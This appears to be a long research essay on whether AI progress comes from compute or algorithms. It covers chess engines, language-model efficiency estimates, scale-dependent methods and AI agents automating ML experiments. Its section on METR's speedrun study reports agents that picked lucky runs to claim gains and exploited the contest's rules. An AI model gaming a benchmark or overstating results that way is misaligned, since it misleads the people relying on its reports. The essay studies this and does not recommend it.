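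Moravec's chart in *Power and Presence* (1998) shows chess programs rising from a rating of 800 in 1956 to more than 2,700 in 1997. He attributed most of that rise to a ten-million-fold increase in search, which is about 23 doublings. If search explained the whole rise, each doubling would have added about 80 points, which is believable. But a better program can also search more positions on the same machine, so the ten-million-fold figure doesn't measure hardware alone.

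The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a cleaner test in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* It measures how little computing power a new program needs to beat an old program running on the computer it was written for. It also measures how much computing power the old program needs to keep up with the new one when the new one runs on a modern computer.

A contributor to the forum LessWrong who writes as hippke ran versions of both tests. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke took Stockfish 8, one of the strongest chess programs without a neural network, and played 10,000 matches between the full program, slowed-down copies of it and some older programs. At full speed Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives the result for the hardware of 1997, an ordinary 300 MHz Pentium II, as about 3,000.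 Deep Blue had needed 480 special chess chips to beat Kasparov that year. By hippke's estimate, Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on a desktop computer from 1994. (The test didn't reduce the memory, which may flatter the oldest machines.)

So desktop computers were fast enough for world-class chess years before Deep Blue, but nobody had written a good enough program. The test is good evidence for McCarthy's side, and it shows that Deep Blue used far more computing power than a champion-level program needs to run. But the people who wrote Stockfish 8 worked on much faster computers, so the test doesn't show that anyone could have found such a program with a 1994 computer.

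*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* runs the opposite test, comparing Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over those eight years, the number of positions a good desktop processor could examine each second rose roughly eightfold, from 10 million to 78 million. Giving the old program eight times the computing power raised its rating by 189 points. That was 30% of the total improvement if the total is taken as 631 points, or 50% if it is taken as 379. Hippke concluded that compute explained 30–50% of recent progress in chess and better algorithms explained the rest.

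The old program needed 32 times the computing power to match the new one, so better software was worth five doublings of computing power. Better hardware was worth three, or 38% of the total, which is well within hippke's range.

Christiano's two tests can give different results, because programmers write for the computers they have. In his example, the new program beats the old one with 1% of the old hardware, a hundredfold improvement, but the old program needs 10,000 times the new hardware to compete. The extra factor of a hundred arises because the new program is better suited to large computers. Hippke used different programs and periods for the two tests, so we can't tell how big this effect is in chess.

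### Why hardware and algorithms improve together

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected data on chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, some machine learning, and two kinds of general problem solver. In many of these areas, better algorithms contributed 50–100% as much as better hardware, so hardware accounted for between half and two thirds of the combined gain. The improvements were mostly small and formed a fairly smooth curve.

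Hernandez and Brown (2020) explain in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that Grace estimated how much each doubling of hardware improved performance in chess and Go, then attributed the rest of the improvement to software. The obvious weakness of this method is that any error in the hardware estimate carries over to the software estimate. Grace also suggested treating her figures as optimistic, since people pay more attention to problems where progress is fast, and problems with good measures probably improve faster than others.

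A later direct test of SAT solvers, which look for a way to make a complicated logical statement true, had a similar result. Fichte and colleagues (2020) compared new solvers on old computers with old solvers on new ones. Gwern, an independent writer who collects such results, reports that they found roughly equal gains from hardware and software since 2000, with software slightly ahead.

Computing power grows through spending as well as better chips. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) covers chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, and found that designers had paid to increase their computing power faster than hardware improved.

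It is odd that chipmaking and algorithms have improved at such similar speeds. According to MIRI's announcement of Grace's report, Hanson had already discussed one of her findings. He suggested that better hardware speeds up the discovery of algorithms. A faster computer lets a researcher test more candidates and can make an old idea practical for the first time. If Hanson is right, hardware caused some of the progress that Grace's figures attribute to algorithms, and two thirds is too low an estimate of hardware's share. But the similar speeds could have other causes, such as growing budgets that paid for both better computers and more researchers.

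### How fast language models become more efficient

For language models, researchers usually define algorithmic progress as the fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If last year's methods needed 10²⁴ FLOP and this year's need a quarter of that, progress was fourfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two ways to estimate it. One is to pick a level of performance and see how much less compute each later model needed to reach it. The other is to fit a statistical model to many systems at once.

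The result of the first way depends heavily on the performance level chosen. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the image classifier of 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that the compute a classifier needs halves every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, but every 0.67 months for 88% accuracy. These rates equal threefold and roughly 250,000-fold progress a year, respectively.

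The best-known statistical estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Their model, as Whitfill (2025) sets it out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, is

L = E + A / (N × q_N)^α + B / (D × q_D)^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, and E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and D is the amount of training text. The two q factors represent how efficiently a model uses its parameters and its text, and the estimate assumes they grow exponentially over time. A, B, α and β are constants. The resulting estimate was about threefold a year.

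This treats every company as equally efficient on any given day, which is clearly false. Whitfill pointed out that a company whose methods are better in ways the data don't record may also choose a different amount of compute. The model can then attribute the effect of one to the other. Anson Ho, the study's first author, called this a potentially devastating rebuttal in his piece for Epoch AI and accepted that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

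Newer estimates are mostly higher, and their ranges are very wide. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) combined many tests into one scale of capability and tried several methods. Aaron Scher of MIRI's Technical Governance Team published estimates the same year, as did Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. The table uses Epoch AI's summary.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
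| --- | --- | --- |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, simpler regression | 20 times | 7 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct comparison of models | 10 times | 2 to 400 |
| Scher, 2025, overall guess | 20 times | 2 to 200 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 times | 2 to 40 |

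Comparing individual models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold gain in efficiency repeated every month, it would compound to more than 200 million-fold a year (5¹²). Ho's best guess is about tenfold a year, including gains from training after the text-prediction stage, and he thinks it could easily be anywhere from twofold to fiftyfold.

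Estimates that agree may still measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that all put the halving time at six to eight months. Two of them measure the cost of training a model, but the third measures the cost of running one, which has fallen largely because companies train small models to imitate big ones.

Much of this progress may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of published model designs and public text collections, with one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the better text was worth a factor of 12 and the better designs a factor of 3.7. These factors multiply to 44, but the combined improvement was only about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57 times a year.

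Patel and Han warn that larger models may benefit less from carefully chosen text, and that the main use of the newer designs was to make very large training runs possible. Still, their result supports Brooks's earlier claim that people would end up putting their knowledge into the training sets. The result is also consistent with progress through trial and error. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt noted that many improvements in data are the kind one can find by training models on different text and seeing which does best.

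### Gains that need a large computer

All the statistical estimates above treat a better method as a fixed multiplier, worth the same on a small computer as on a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looking for the source of the 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 that the 2024 estimate implies.

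The researchers began with a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and swapped its parts for older or alternative ones. After each swap, they measured how much more compute the altered network needed to reach the same loss as the original.

| Part | Change | Gain in efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normalisation, which keeps numbers inside the network in a manageable range | Applied before each step instead of after | 1.87 times |
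| Optimiser, the rule for adjusting the parameters | SGD to AdamW | 1.67 times |
| Position encoding, which keeps track of word order | Sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44 times |
| Activation function, a formula that transforms signals between layers | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17 times |
| Learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of adjustments during training | Several common versions | Less than 1.05 times |

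Gundlach and colleagues then built a "Retro" Transformer with old versions of everything in the table except the optimiser. Multiplying the separate gains suggests the modern network should be 3.55 times as efficient as this one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They compare measuring the gains separately to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would do worse there than it did in a Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

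Even moving from the LSTM, the type of network that Transformers replaced after 2017, to a modern Transformer gave only a 7.9-fold gain at this small scale. Gundlach and colleagues added published estimates for three improvements they hadn't tested: better data, better ways of splitting text into units, and networks that use only some of their parameters for each word. That brought the total gain to about 76-fold, still 290 times too small.

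Next they trained each type of network at many sizes and fitted the part of the loss that training can remove to a curve:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

C is the training compute, and a larger α means that the network gains more from each increase in compute. The modern Transformer had an α of 0.093 and the Retro version 0.089, so the parts in the table help by about the same factor at any size. The LSTM's α was only 0.067. On these curves the Transformer's advantage grows roughly as

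C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

Every tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. Gundlach and colleagues found a factor of 7.9 at a fairly high loss and 29 at a lower one.

They found one other gain that depends on scale. A developer has to decide how to divide a compute budget between a bigger network and more text. Influential advice from 2020 favoured bigger networks too strongly, and researchers corrected it in 2022. The correction saves more compute as training runs get larger.

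Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the computing power used to train a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale, the move from LSTMs to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, the corrected advice 3.7 and everything else about 2.6, for a combined factor of 3,360. This is nearly 12 doublings, and more than 10 of them (88%) come from the first two changes, which depend on scale.

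The extrapolation is very long, because the experiments used less than a ten-thousandth of that compute. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could range from 485 to 35,860, and a less favourable version of the same check gives a range from 17 to more than two million. Better tuning might also have improved the LSTMs, which few people have tried to scale up. But in each of these checks, the same two changes account for most of the gain.

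Compute can't be credited with 88% of the progress, because the extra compute would have produced much less without a new idea, the Transformer. But the gain from the Transformer was less than tenfold on a small computer and hundreds of times on a large one. McCarthy's supporters can point out that a single new design produced 72% of the doublings. Moravec's supporters can point out that almost nobody could have benefited from it without much more computing power.

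The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. If a company trains the same modern design every year with a growing budget, its efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. The threefold yearly gain could therefore come largely from using a few old ideas on ever larger computers, rather than from a steady supply of new ones.

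Cunningham and colleagues accept that the fixed multiplier is wrong, and describe an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to use them. A sudden leap in algorithms would then achieve little until training compute increased. They also offer a less gloomy explanation, which is that researchers may have found methods that suit large computers because they kept getting larger ones, as Christiano suspected of chess programmers. If compute had stopped growing, researchers might have looked for methods that work well at a fixed size.

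### Compute and researchers grew together

To decide between these explanations, we would want to know how much progress the same researchers would have made with less compute. This is hard to infer from the historical record because AI companies added people and chips at the same time.

Suppose that the number of researchers grows by 50% a year, compute grows fourfold and efficiency triples. (These figures are only for illustration.) A simple model would be

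yearly efficiency gain = 1.5^a × 4^b = 3

where a is the effect of researchers and b the effect of compute. Many pairs of values fit perfectly, and they make very different predictions about what happens when one of the two stops growing.

| Explanation | a | b | Yearly gain if compute stops growing | Yearly gain if hiring stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers did everything | 2.7 | 0 | 3 times | None |
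| Equal shares | 1.35 | 0.4 | 1.7 times | 1.7 times |
| Compute did everything | 0 | 0.8 | None | 3 times |

More years of the same steady growth wouldn't help us choose between the three explanations, since all of them would still fit equally well. Comparing companies helps only a little, because the ones with the most chips also tend to employ the most researchers. And if Hanson is right that hardware helps people find algorithms, some of the progress that seems to come from researchers is also due to computing power.

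Epoch AI notes that the usual models of a software intelligence explosion make this problem worse. In some, all software progress comes from research effort, and in others it comes from a mixture of effort and experiment compute, but apparently none allows for gains that come simply from larger training runs. These models may therefore overstate how much researchers have contributed to past progress and how much AI researchers would add.

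A period in which only one of the two grew would help. The 1 MIPS freeze looks like one, but the field as a whole was still buying more computers. More recently, Epoch AI observed that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and it thinks better data is probably the reason. That counts against the idea that progress comes only from larger training runs. But OpenAI's computing capacity, measured in gigawatts, roughly tripled in 2025, so its researchers may have had far more compute for experiments. Epoch AI suggests studying how software progress changes when researchers run short of compute, and repeating experiments like those of Gundlach and colleagues with much larger models.

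## Whether new methods need large experiments

Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer helps far more on a large computer than on a small one. This needn't slow discovery if researchers can recognise such a method in a small test, because a shortage of compute would then hardly hold them back. But if they can't trust a result until they have tried the method at close to the size of the best models, every test will need more compute as those models grow.

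Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's compute bill for training, research and internal use rose about fivefold in a year, from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $5.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Suppose a company's research budget keeps growing at that rate, and that the company has a thousand ideas to try but can afford only ten tests in the first year.

| Cost of one test | Tests in the fourth year | Years to test 1,000 ideas |
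| --- | --- | --- |
| Stays the same | 1,250 | 3.7 |
| Grows 2.5-fold a year | 80 | 6.7 |
| Grows fivefold a year | 10 | 100 |

In the last row, the company spends 125 times as much in its fourth year as in its first but doesn't run any more tests than it did then. Whitfill and Wu note, in setting out their production function, that if a test at a thousandth of full size is reliable, a company can run a thousand times as many. This company would then finish the list in about five weeks. But if the tests have to stay at a thousandth of full size as full size grows, the number it can run still doesn't increase from year to year.

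### What 36 innovations cost

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, measured the compute used in tests that succeeded. He listed 36 innovations that went into two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3, or into their predecessors. The innovations include network designs, ways of preparing text and ways of spreading the work over many chips. For each one, he added up the compute used to train every model in the original paper. The table converts some of his figures into dollars, assuming $2 per GPU-hour and 25% utilisation.

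| Innovation | Year | FLOP | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | 2017 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | $40 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | $90 |
| Rotary position encoding | 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | $220 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to run part of the Transformer | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | $1,400 |
| Corrected advice on dividing compute between network size and text | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ | $240,000 |
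| Multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's change to the Transformer | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ | $350,000 |
| Multi-token prediction, or training a model to predict several words ahead | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | $870,000 |

Nine of the 36 methods needed almost no training. Most of these do an existing calculation in a more convenient order, so a few training steps are enough to check that the answer is unchanged. But they can still need a lot of hardware. One used the equivalent of about 350 H100s, the Nvidia chip researchers often use as a unit of computing power.

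Barnett then asked how many of the innovations a legal cap on compute would have ruled out. A cap at the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half, as would a limit of eight H100s. He concluded that caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American restrictions on chip exports would not slow it much in rival countries.

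Sorting his list by date makes that conclusion look less secure for the future.

| Date of innovation | Number | Possible with 10²¹ FLOP | With 10²² | With 10²³ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 2021 | 15 | 12 | 14 | 15 |
| 2022 and 2023 | 13 | 6 | 9 | 11 |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Barnett found that compute per innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), excluding the nine innovations that needed almost no training. The compute a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were spending more on each innovation. If the trend continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP, and Barnett accepts that a cap at that level might slow progress.

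The trend doesn't show that new methods need larger experiments. Groups with more hardware used more compute, and a researcher with a thousand chips has little reason to use only eight. Barnett expects that researchers under a cap would run smaller tests and stop the unpromising ones sooner. But he could count only published work, so his figures leave out failed ideas, early attempts and much of the later work to confirm that a method still works at full size. The Transformer's $90 covers only one successful attempt, while the discovery claim is about how many attempts researchers had to make.

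### Methods that look worse when small

A small test of a new method is useful only if its result also holds for large models. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) divided innovations into compute-independent ones, which help by a similar factor at any size, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or do harm until the model is large. From published results, they estimated that the Transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50, and that networks which use only some of their parameters for each word reduce it by a factor of 7 to 11. They classed both as compute-dependent. Two innovations that they classed as compute-independent, rotary position encoding and layer normalisation, each reduce compute by a factor of about 1.7.

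They also trained small versions of GPT-2, with 50 million and 110 million parameters, and changed one part at a time. Each model trained for 50,000 steps. The gain is the number of steps the ordinary model took to reach a given loss, divided by the number the altered model took, so a gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
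| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory when the model runs | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention, which lets each word draw on only some of the earlier ones | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues take this as support for their two groups, since the last two changes did much less harm in the larger model. But the combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent changes fell by almost half when the model only doubled in size. A company that had assumed the 3.48 would hold for a model a thousand times larger would have been badly wrong. The gain may have shrunk because the models were far from fully trained, as a full-size version needs about 600,000 steps. Gundlach and colleagues compared networks over a wider range of sizes and found that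 parts of this kind help by about the same factor across that range.

The last row also appears to contain a mistake. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a lower loss than the ordinary network (3.42 against 3.54), which by the paper's definition should give a gain above 1. If the losses are right, sparse attention is a better example than the paper claims, because a researcher who tested it only at 50 million parameters would have rejected a method that works at 110 million.

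Sanderson and colleagues also cite earlier research in which LSTMs were more efficient than Transformers at small scale, an advantage that did not carry over to larger models. The 2020 advice on how to divide a compute budget did not carry over either.

But a method can depend on scale and still be discovered in a small experiment. The estimate that the Transformer saves at least a factor of 20 comes from translation models, and the Transformer in that comparison took only 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train, or about $7 of computing. Its advantage was already noticeable at that size, though the advantage later grew much larger. Researchers are more likely to miss a method that starts out worse than the one it should replace.

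### Predicting a large run from small ones

Laboratories guard against this by testing a method at several sizes and looking at the trend. A scaling law is a curve fitted to such results. In the usual form, which Gundlach and colleagues used, the removable part of the loss falls by a constant percentage for every tenfold increase in compute.

Suppose the old method has the exponent measured for the LSTM, 0.067, and a new one has the Transformer's, 0.093. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, the new method's removable loss is 20% higher than the old one's, so a researcher who tested only at that scale would reject it. But the gap shrinks to 13% at 10¹⁹ FLOP and 6% at 10²⁰. If both curves continue, the new method will catch up at about 10²¹ FLOP and have a 16% lower removable loss at 10²⁴. The three small runs together use about one nine-thousandth as much compute as one run at 10²⁴.

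Extrapolating from small tests is risky because an error of 0.01 in one exponent would put the prediction for 10²⁴ FLOP out by about 10%, more than half of the advantage the researchers hoped to find. Companies pay for larger tests because they make the extrapolation shorter and safer. By Barnett's figures, the scaling experiments for Llama 3 took 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, or about 74,000 GPU-hours at 25% utilisation. They let Meta choose the size of its network and the amount of text with some confidence, using about a four-hundredth of the 31 million GPU-hours it took to train the largest Llama 3.1 model.

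The settings used in training also have to carry over from small models to large ones. A step size that suits a small network can make a large one unstable, and searching for a good one at full scale would mean repeating the largest run many times. Researchers have therefore worked out rules for rescaling the step size and the initial parameters as a network gets wider, so that the best settings for a small model remain close to the best for a large one. Trying 100 combinations on a model that needs a thousandth of the compute then uses a tenth as much compute as one full run. The rules are most useful when the models differ only in width, and they don't guarantee that a new design will be worth using at full size.

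Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, described how his company combines these stages in a 2025 podcast that Sanderson and colleagues quote. Researchers look at many ideas, "winnowing ones that seem to work well at small scale", then try those at medium and larger scale before adding them to the final model. A hypothetical company might test 1,000 ideas, each using a ten-thousandth of the final run's compute, then 50 at a hundredth each and five at a tenth each. The first stage would use a tenth as much compute as the final run, and each of the other two would use half as much.

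1,000 ÷ 10,000 + 50 ÷ 100 + 5 ÷ 10 = 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.1 final runs

The company drops 95% of the ideas at the first stage, which uses only 9% of the compute. Both sides may therefore be right about how much compute experiments need. Most ideas can be tested with little compute, but most of the total still goes to confirming a few of them at larger sizes. These larger tests are also the most likely to need more compute as the final run grows.

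### Where the compute goes

Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 is the most detailed breakdown of a leading company's compute.

| Use | Spending | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final training runs of released models | $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Experiments, unreleased models, synthetic data and other R&D | $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Serving users | $1.8 billion | 26% |

GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of the first row. Epoch AI thinks its final run used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, which would cost around $400 million at the middle of those ranges. The second row is less certain. OpenAI's documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so it doubled the $1 billion. If it had assumed three, the row would be $1 billion larger.

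Later figures, such as OpenAI's even split between R&D and serving users in 2025, are less detailed. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic describes its compute in its filing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". The company doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving.

These figures allow a rough check on whether companies can run more experiments each year. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and that projections put the 2025 figure at about $9 billion. If each dollar bought 1.3 times as much compute in 2025, the larger budget would buy about 2.3 times as much in total. If the compute needed per experiment grew 2.53-fold, the rate on Barnett's list, OpenAI could run slightly fewer experiments in 2025 than in 2024, despite spending nearly twice as much. OpenAI's total computing power grew faster than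 its spending, so the number of experiments may have risen a little, but it probably grew far more slowly than the budget.

### Developers with a tenth of the compute

American export controls limit the chips Chinese companies can buy, which creates something like a natural experiment. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Anson Ho, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If new methods needed experiments near the size of the largest models, such companies should be far behind.

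Companies with less computing power have stayed fairly close to the leaders. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that exchanges data more slowly. The model performed at least as well as the Llama 3.1 model that took Meta 31 million GPU-hours, though some people doubt DeepSeek's figure. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering, took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and speculatively guesses that OpenAI's earlier o1 took ten times as much.

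Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. Its 2026 measurements compare open models, many of them Chinese, with closed ones. *Our latest work* reported that open models were four months behind in May. *Data Insights* reported that the lag in cyber capabilities was six to seven months in October and that the best open model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

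Seven months is a short delay for such a large difference in resources. If compute quadruples every year, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute will take about 20 months to reach the leader's present level. Something other than growth in compute has therefore made up more than half of those 20 months.

Chinese developers complain about the shortage of chips. DeepSeek's chief executive said that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Tang Jie of Z.ai said the gap with the United States may be widening. In written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Kyle Chan described companies that had to rely on better algorithms and engineering because they lacked chips. Brookings reports that Moonshot AI, for instance, has trained a reasoning model to work with very low-precision numbers, which makes it cheaper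 to run.

Ho thinks a shortage of compute can also push companies to try risky ideas that would save a lot of it, whereas a leading company has more to lose if an enormous training run fails. However, one Chinese AI leader quoted in eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* said Chinese developers are experts at getting the most from few GPUs but lack "a risk-taking spirit to define the next paradigm". If he is right, the shortage of ideas is partly cultural, though a company that can run only a few large tests also has good reason to be cautious.

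The natural experiment has serious flaws. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute, though the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese companies have also trained models on the outputs of stronger American ones, a practice called distillation. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent and have stayed close through distillation and gaps in the export rules. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has an interest in that explanation. Brookings considers distillation "likely only a partial factor".

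Distillation can transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability to another model with only about four billion tokens (short pieces of text), and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. But smaller receiving models do worse. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Ho guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. Distillation mainly reduces the compute needed to train a good model, so its success is little evidence of how many experiments it takes to discover a new method.

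Published work and open models affect discovery more directly, because they spare other companies many of the leaders' failed experiments. After OpenAI released o1, several companies built reasoning models within months. In *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, aiproem relays a secondhand account that DeepSeek's open releases give other Chinese laboratories a strong base model, and that these laboratories close the rest of the gap with further training.

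Yet copying hasn't replaced their own experiments. Z.ai spends about as small a share of its R&D compute budget on final runs as OpenAI does. MiniMax's share is larger, but it falls to about 12% if Denain and Wu leave out its video models. They warn that this figure is too low because the total still includes the cost of researching those models. Both companies spend much less than OpenAI, however. Z.ai spent $216 million on R&D compute in the year to mid-2025, about 4% of what OpenAI spent in 2024. Catching up seems to take many experiments, but far less compute than leading does.

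This doesn't show that the leaders could have made their discoveries with as little compute. Ho points out that Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI, which have plenty of compute. But these companies can also afford the best researchers, and Google developed the Transformer in experiments on a single machine with eight GPUs. Seven of the innovations on Barnett's list, including AdamW and FlashAttention, came from academic groups.

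DeepSeek's own inventions are better evidence of what a company short of chips can discover. Barnett attributes five of the 17 innovations he lists for DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek. Four of them took between 8.6 × 10²² and 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP each, thousands of times as much as the Transformer did, so even DeepSeek used fairly large experiments. The computing for all five cost about $1.2 million, roughly a fifth of the cost of the final training run. A company with a tenth of the leaders' compute can easily afford that, unless the ideas it tried and dropped cost many times more.

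## What happens when AI agents run the experiments

Testing many ideas takes people as well as chips, because somebody has to think of each experiment, write the code and read the result. During 2025 and 2026, AI companies began giving this work to AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and use the output to choose their next step. If researchers find better methods by trial and error, cheap agents should speed up the search until another resource runs short.

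In the basic loop, an agent proposes a change to a program, runs the new version, scores it, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works this way. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it keeps a population of programs, a language model alters some of the better ones, and an evaluator, which the user typically provides, scores the results. This is close to the evolutionary search Moravec described in 1976, except that a language model's changes aren't random, so the search should need far fewer trials than evolution did.

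### Ten thousand dollars for one second

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. METR (2026), a group that measures what AI agents can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Methods from the contest can also be useful at a much larger scale. One early record introduced Muon, a rule for adjusting parameters that was later used to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

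In July 2026, METR (2026) reported on AI agents that started from record 78, which takes about 86 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had 32 H100s to itself. METR told the agents to explore ideas with a few runs and confirm the promising ones with eight, because results vary by chance. In most cases, 70–90% of the money went to experiments. In five days, 32 chips have time for at most about 20,000 training runs, so the agents could run many trials.

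GPT-5.5 tried about 650 versions of the program. METR re-ran the apparent improvements more than 40 times each and found a real gain of about 1%. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5%, or 1.3 seconds. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, also seemed to make progress, but it disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. These models had selected lucky runs, a mistake people also make when they tune a method carelessly.

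Some of the changes were good. GPT-5.5 timed the steps of a training run, then rewrote the code that loads the text, which saved about 0.4%. Others only exploited the contest's rules, for example by freezing part of the network once the loss was within a thousandth of the target. The maintainer would have accepted roughly 70% of the ideas, but described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models.

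To compare the agents with people, METR interviewed two leading contributors and estimated that a 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, which costs $2,500. At that rate, $10,000 would buy a 4% improvement from people. Agents are better value on small budgets, and METR estimates that Opus 4.8 stays ahead of people up to a break-even point of about $3,300. This figure is very uncertain, because the break-even point would be over $14,000 if a 1% improvement from people costs $10,000, and only $120 if it costs $1,000. METR's estimate of human effort is probably too low, since it leaves out the research papers that inspired some records and about 500 hours that one contributor spent thinking and chatting about ideas.

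The two contributors needed very little computing power. Each had spent $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records, and most of their time went on ideas that failed. One of them said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." That's to be expected when a trial takes a minute and a half, and we can't infer much from it about experiments that need thousands of chips.

Newer agents may do better. METR didn't test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the company Prime Intellect reports its agents beat a human baseline on the same contest in a large automated search.

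### Three times faster, then 52 times

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports far larger gains on a similar task. With each release, Anthropic gives the new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. By the company's own measurements, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

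An agent with the same skill could produce a 52-fold gain on one program and a 1.5% gain on another. Anthropic warns that the gain depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code has, and warns against reading it as a real-world training speed-up. People had already spent two years improving the NanoGPT code and had found most of the easy improvements. The rise from 3 to 52 is good evidence that agents have become much better at this kind of work. But experts have also spent years on the code that companies use for their largest models, so the gains there are probably closer to those on NanoGPT.

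METR compares the agents to apple pickers who can reach only the lower branches. The agents quickly find the improvements within their reach and then run out, while people can go on to harder ones. If this is right, running an agent twice won't double the gain. More computing power would help only up to a point, as with Lenat's AM, and the next advance would come from a better agent.

### Half an hour for each trial

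A larger study applied the loop to AI safety. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, worked on ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read what the others had tried, chose a training method, wrote a short paper about it and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five tests. For each test it calculated

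share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

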